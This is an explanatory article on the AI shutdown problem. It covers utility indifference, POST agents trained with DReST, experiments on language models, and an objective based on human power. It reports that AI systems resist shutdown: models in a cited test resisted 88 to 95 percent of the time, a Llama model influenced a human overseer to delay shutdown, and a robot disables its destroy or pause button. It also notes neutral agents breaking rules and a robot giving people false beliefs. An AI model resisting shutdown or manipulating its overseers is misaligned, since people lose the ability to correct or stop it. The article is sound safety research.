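A hedge against power doesn't make an agent willing to let people switch it off. In the village with the railway station, the fully hedged beach lover still scores 0.5 for every hour at the beach. After shutdown, its reward and power would both be zero, so it would score 0. It therefore has a reason to keep running. Some researchers have tried to make agents neutral about shutdown itself. Others have the broader aim of getting AI systems to protect or increase people's power.

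### Compensation for shutdown

In 2010, Stuart Armstrong, who later raised the subagent objection, proposed a method called utility indifference. It adds a correcting term to the agent's utility function, so that the agent always expects the same utility from shutdown as from staying on. For example:

- Without the term, staying on is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 2, so the agent would give up as much as 8 to avoid shutdown.
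- With a payment of 8 for shutdown, both are worth 10, so the agent has no reason to cause or prevent it.

This is a full hedge against one event, and the compensating reward has to be exactly right. If it is only 7, the agent still has a reason to resist shutdown, and if it is 9, the agent has a reason to provoke people into shutting it down.

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) describe two further problems, which they credit to a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues. The first is that the agent acts as if shutdown were impossible. Suppose there is an even chance that people will shut it down. A careful plan is worth 9 if the agent keeps running and 8 if it is shut down, while a hasty plan is worth 10 if it keeps running and 0 if it is shut down. The careful plan is worth more on average, 8.5 compared with 5. But compensation raises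 the value of shutdown to 9 under the careful plan and to 10 under the hasty one, so the agent picks the hasty plan.

The second problem is that the agent has no incentive to preserve its ability to shut down safely. If its off-switch is wearing out, repairing it would lower the agent's score from 10 to 9. A fully insured homeowner likewise has no financial reason to buy a smoke alarm.

### Agents without preferences about length

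*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes a method that doesn't need exact compensation. A trajectory is a possible sequence of states and actions, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent is meant to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, a condition Thornley calls POST. Thornley defines preference by behavior, so an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

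Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent. An agent that is indifferent between collecting one coin on a short trajectory and one coin on a long trajectory will always choose the long one if it offers a second coin. A POST agent would keep choosing at random even if the long trajectory offered a hundred coins. The designer therefore doesn't have to know how much the agent would lose through shutdown.

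To train such agents, Thornley and colleagues use a reward called DReST, short for "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories". The agent goes through the same environment many times without remembering its earlier runs. In run $i$, it gets the following reward for a coin of value $c$:

$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\;\frac{c}{m}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1, $a$ is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, and $k$ is the number of available lengths. Dividing by $m$, the most the agent could collect at the chosen length, makes the best short run and the best long run equally valuable.

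Suppose there are two runs and two lengths, $\lambda$ is 0.9, and the agent always collects everything it can. The first run earns 1. The second earns $0.9^{0.5}$, or about 0.95, if the agent repeats its first choice and $0.9^{-0.5}$, or about 1.05, if it switches. Always choosing the same length therefore earns 1.95. Switching would earn 2.05, but the agent can't remember its first choice, so it does best by tossing a coin each time, which earns 2.00 on average. Thornley and colleagues prove that, with two or more runs, every optimal policy chooses all lengths equally often and collects as much as possible at each.

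The DReST experiments used small grids. In the main grid, a run ends after four steps unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. The best coin within reach is worth 2 without the button and 3 with it. Usefulness is the share of available coins the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length, which is 1 if it chooses both lengths equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Agents trained with DReST scored 0.90 for usefulness and 0.99 for neutrality. Agents trained on coin values alone scored 0.94 for usefulness but 0.20 for neutrality, because they nearly always stepped on the button.

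The method also tolerates errors in $m$. In another grid, Thornley and colleagues left out the division by $m$ and made one coin worth between a tenth and ten times as much as the other. Neutrality stayed above 0.5, the score of an agent that chooses the less common length 11 percent of the time.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on many grids and tested them on new ones. With each of two learning algorithms, DReST agents scored about 0.75 on both measures. On the new grids, they were 11 percent more useful than ordinary agents with one algorithm and 18 percent more useful with the other, although the ordinary agents had done better on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random helps prevent overfitting.

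### From coin tosses to accepting shutdown

An agent that tossed a coin to decide whether to resist shutdown would be dangerous. Thornley argues that this won't happen outside simple grids, because every real action leaves some chance of both early and late shutdown. Together with some other conditions, POST then implies that the agent picks the option $X$ with the highest

$$\sum_{l} u(X \mid l),$$

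where $u(X \mid l)$ is the expected utility of $X$ if shutdown comes at time $l$. The probabilities of the different times don't appear in the formula, so the agent gains nothing by changing them.

For example, suppose an agent can accept an 80 percent chance of early shutdown, or pay 2 to reduce it to 20 percent:

| Option | Value if shutdown is early | Value if it is late | Ordinary expected value | Sum used by a neutral agent |
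|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 10 | 30 | 14 | 40 |
| Resist | 8 | 28 | 24 | 36 |

An ordinary agent resists, and a neutral one accepts.

*Towards shutdownable agents*, an updated account of Cullen and colleagues' project, tests whether language models generalize in this way. The researchers trained two small models on 2,048 prompts that offered a good and a bad option at each of two lengths, with no uncertainty about the outcomes. They then gave the models 500 prompts of a new kind, in which a model could make late shutdown more likely by accepting a lower score at each length. Doing so always raised the expected score, as in the table above.

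| Model | Chance of choosing the longer trajectory | Chance of paying to delay shutdown | Prompts where paying was the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.5% before, 48.7% after | 62.0% before, 29.7% after | 59.4% before, 0.6% after |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.9% before, 50.2% after | 41.8% before, 22.7% after | 53.0% before, 0% after |

The training carried over to a kind of choice the models hadn't practised, which supports Thornley's argument. But in theory a neutral agent never accepts a lower score to influence shutdown, and these models still gave that choice a probability of 23 to 30 percent. The Llama model also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so left its score unchanged or improved it at every length. It may have learned to avoid influencing shutdown rather than to ignore how likely shutdown is. In an earlier version of the experiment, a smaller Llama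 model could delay shutdown by influencing a human overseer, and DReST reduced how often it did so from 91 to 47 percent.

### What neutrality about shutdown costs

Like an agent with Armstrong's compensation, a neutral agent can be reckless. Suppose it can earn 10 by following the rules or 12 by breaking them, and will earn another 100 if it is still running afterwards. Breaking the rules makes early shutdown almost certain. The neutral agent breaks them anyway, because 12 is more than 10 if it is shut down early, and 112 is more than 110 if it isn't. Thornley accepts this problem, but points out that people can then shut the agent down and retrain it to care about the rules.

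Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares this reasoning to the bad argument that you should evade taxes because, whether or not you go to jail, you will be richer if you don't pay. The argument fails because paying makes jail less likely. A neutral agent makes a similar mistake when it ignores that it could get more done by running longer.

Thorstad shows that the loss can grow without limit. If a short run offers one coin and a long run offers $x$, an ordinary agent collects $x$, while a POST agent that chooses between them with equal probability collects $(1+x)/2$ on average. With two lengths, though, the POST agent never loses more than half of the coins. The usefulness score doesn't measure this loss because it only compares runs of the same length. Thornley and colleagues chose this score because an agent that maximized total coins would have to prefer longer runs.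 A neutral agent in a less predictable environment wouldn't choose at random, but it would still refuse to give up even a little for a much longer run.

Thorstad also doubts that this trade-off is necessary. In a test by Schlatter and colleagues, 13 models were solving a list of maths problems when they learned that asking for the next one would trigger their shutdown. Three of them, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 percent of the time. When the prompt told them to comply, the rates fell to 2, 0 and 72 percent. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad concludes that such results are weak evidence that models would resist a clear and well-explained request to prevent a catastrophe. That is a fair reading of these experiments, but POST is meant as a failsafe for models that don't follow instructions.

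### An objective based on people's power

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham propose giving AI systems the goal of increasing people's power. The robot they describe tries to keep many possible goals within people's reach, without trying to learn what people actually want. For each goal, it estimates the person's chance of success, allowing for that person's mistakes, habits and beliefs about other people. It then combines these chances using the logarithmic formula from the first section, in which each chance has the exponent $\zeta$. Someone who can choose freely between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power, and someone with eight such options has 3 bits.

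Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive this formula from axioms:

- If a person's chance at one goal is the same in two situations, that chance shouldn't affect which situation gives them more power. Together with a few simpler conditions, this means that power depends on a sum with one term per goal.
- Reliable success at some goals is better than uncertain success at more of them, so the terms must grow faster than the chances themselves.
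- Delaying every goal equally shouldn't change which situation gives more power. This leaves only terms of the form $C^{\zeta}$, where $C$ is the chance of success and $\zeta$ is greater than 1.
- When two situations don't affect each other, a person's power in them should add up, which requires the logarithm.

A second set of axioms determines how to combine different people's power. The robot must treat everyone alike and prefer to move power from stronger people to weaker ones. Adding an all-powerful person to the population must not change the result. The aggregate is then

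$$H = -\log_2 \sum_{j} 2^{-\xi I_j},$$

where $I_j$ is person $j$'s power in bits and $\xi$ sets the aversion to inequality. Similar formulas discourage the robot from trading power now for power later and from taking risks with it. The robot chooses actions with higher long-term scores more often, but not always, to limit the harm if the measure misses something important.

### When helping some people disempowers others

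With $\xi = 1$, the formula gives these results:

| Power of each person, in bits | Aggregate power |
|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 10 | −0.001 |
| 1, 1 and 1 | −0.58 |
| 0, 3 and 3 | −0.32 |

In a group of two, the robot would never take away one person's last choice between two options to benefit the other, however much the other gained, but in a group of three it would do so if the other two gained enough. Heitzig and Potham prove that the protection holds against gains by up to $2^{\xi}-1$ other people who start with 1 bit each. Protecting one person against gains by a million others would therefore take a $\xi$ of about 20, and Heitzig and Potham used 1 in their experiment.

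They acknowledge that the robot may redistribute power between people. They aren't sure this is undesirable, since it happens only when the aggregate rises. They also haven't studied how people use their power over each other. For example, giving one person a key may make another person's home less secure, even if the robot takes nothing from anyone directly.

### How the robot would behave

The 2025 experiment placed a robot and one person in a small grid, where a locked door blocked the person's way to some of the squares. The robot didn't know which square the person wanted to reach. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behavior without a specified task, but a test with one person can't show what happens when people's interests conflict.

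Heitzig and Potham's other examples are calculations. In one, the robot would limit the number of options it offers, because people make more mistakes when they have more to choose from. The best number is about $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$, where $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the right option. With $\zeta = 2$, this gives about 6 options for $\beta = 2$ and 19 for $\beta = 3$.

The robot would also ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time and values each goal 1 percent less for every step of delay. If the robot obeys immediately, the person's chance of success, discounted for delay, is 0.89. Asking once raises it to 0.96, but asking a second time lowers it slightly, because the extra delay and the risk of a mistaken "no" outweigh the benefit.

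The robot also has a reason to make commitments, such as labelling a button with what it will do, because people can plan better when they know how it will react. It would usually split resources equally, and it would follow social norms that help people achieve their goals.

The robot's response to shutdown is more worrying. If its help makes people more powerful, destroying it would permanently reduce their power. In most of the cases Heitzig and Potham analyze, the robot therefore disables a button that would destroy it. It keeps a pause button working unless it expects people to press it too often or considers its own help too valuable to interrupt. A robot that overestimates how helpful it is could disable the pause button too.

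They concede several other risks. The robot might give people false beliefs about each other if this helped them cooperate. It might gain more power than the people it helps, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. Errors in its model of the world could lead to wishful thinking. They call for independent experts to try to break the whole approach.

### Is neutrality a good target?

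A power-neutral agent has no reason to protect human control. For example, an agent with an exposure of 1 might have access to a company's accounts, which raises both its power and the attainable utility of its goal from 0.3 to 0.8. It can keep the access, return it to the company or give it to a criminal. A full hedge gives all three options the same score, so even a small favor from the criminal could lead the agent to give the criminal access. The agent may also refuse power it needs for its task, as the agent with goal c did in the four-state example.

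Reducing an AI's power doesn't reliably increase people's power either. In Harris's experiments, the two moved in opposite directions when the agents had unrelated goals, but together when the agents had the same goals.

Heitzig and Potham's objective at least counts what happens to people, but it doesn't necessarily favor the rightful owner. If the company's manager has 3 bits of power, the criminal has 1, and access to the accounts is worth 1 more bit to either, the aggregate is higher if the criminal gets access (1.42) than if the manager does (0.83). The robot might still return the access if it expects the criminal to harm others or if people rely on property rights, but this depends on the robot having an accurate model of society.

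The best argument for a power hedge is that it needs less knowledge about people:

| Design | What the designer has to estimate | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for shutdown | The value the agent loses through shutdown | It neglects its off-switch |
| POST | The time of shutdown and, roughly, the best score at each length | It seeks resources for use before shutdown |
| Power hedge | Power and the goal's exposure to it | It resists shutdown or gives power to the wrong people |
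| Human-power objective | People's possible goals and behavior, and how the world responds | It resists destruction or takes power from a minority |

A designer can hedge a robot's exposure to money and computing hardware without deciding how to weigh one person's freedom against another's. This helps if estimates of human power are poor, but it also makes neutrality more suitable as a secondary safeguard than as the main goal.

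A designer can also combine these designs. In principle, the DReST factor can multiply any reward, including a hedged one. The designer would have to add a constant to keep the total reward for each run positive, since otherwise the factor would shrink losses for repeated run lengths and encourage the agent to repeat them. Heitzig and Potham also suggest using human power as a constraint on some other objective, for example by requiring that human power never fall below its starting level. A hedged agent with this constraint would have a reason not to hand power to someone who would use it to disempower others.

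But the floor could conflict with neutrality about shutdown. If people depend on the agent, switching it off might push their power below the floor, which would give the agent a reason to resist. The designer would need to exempt any loss of power that people cause by shutting the agent down.
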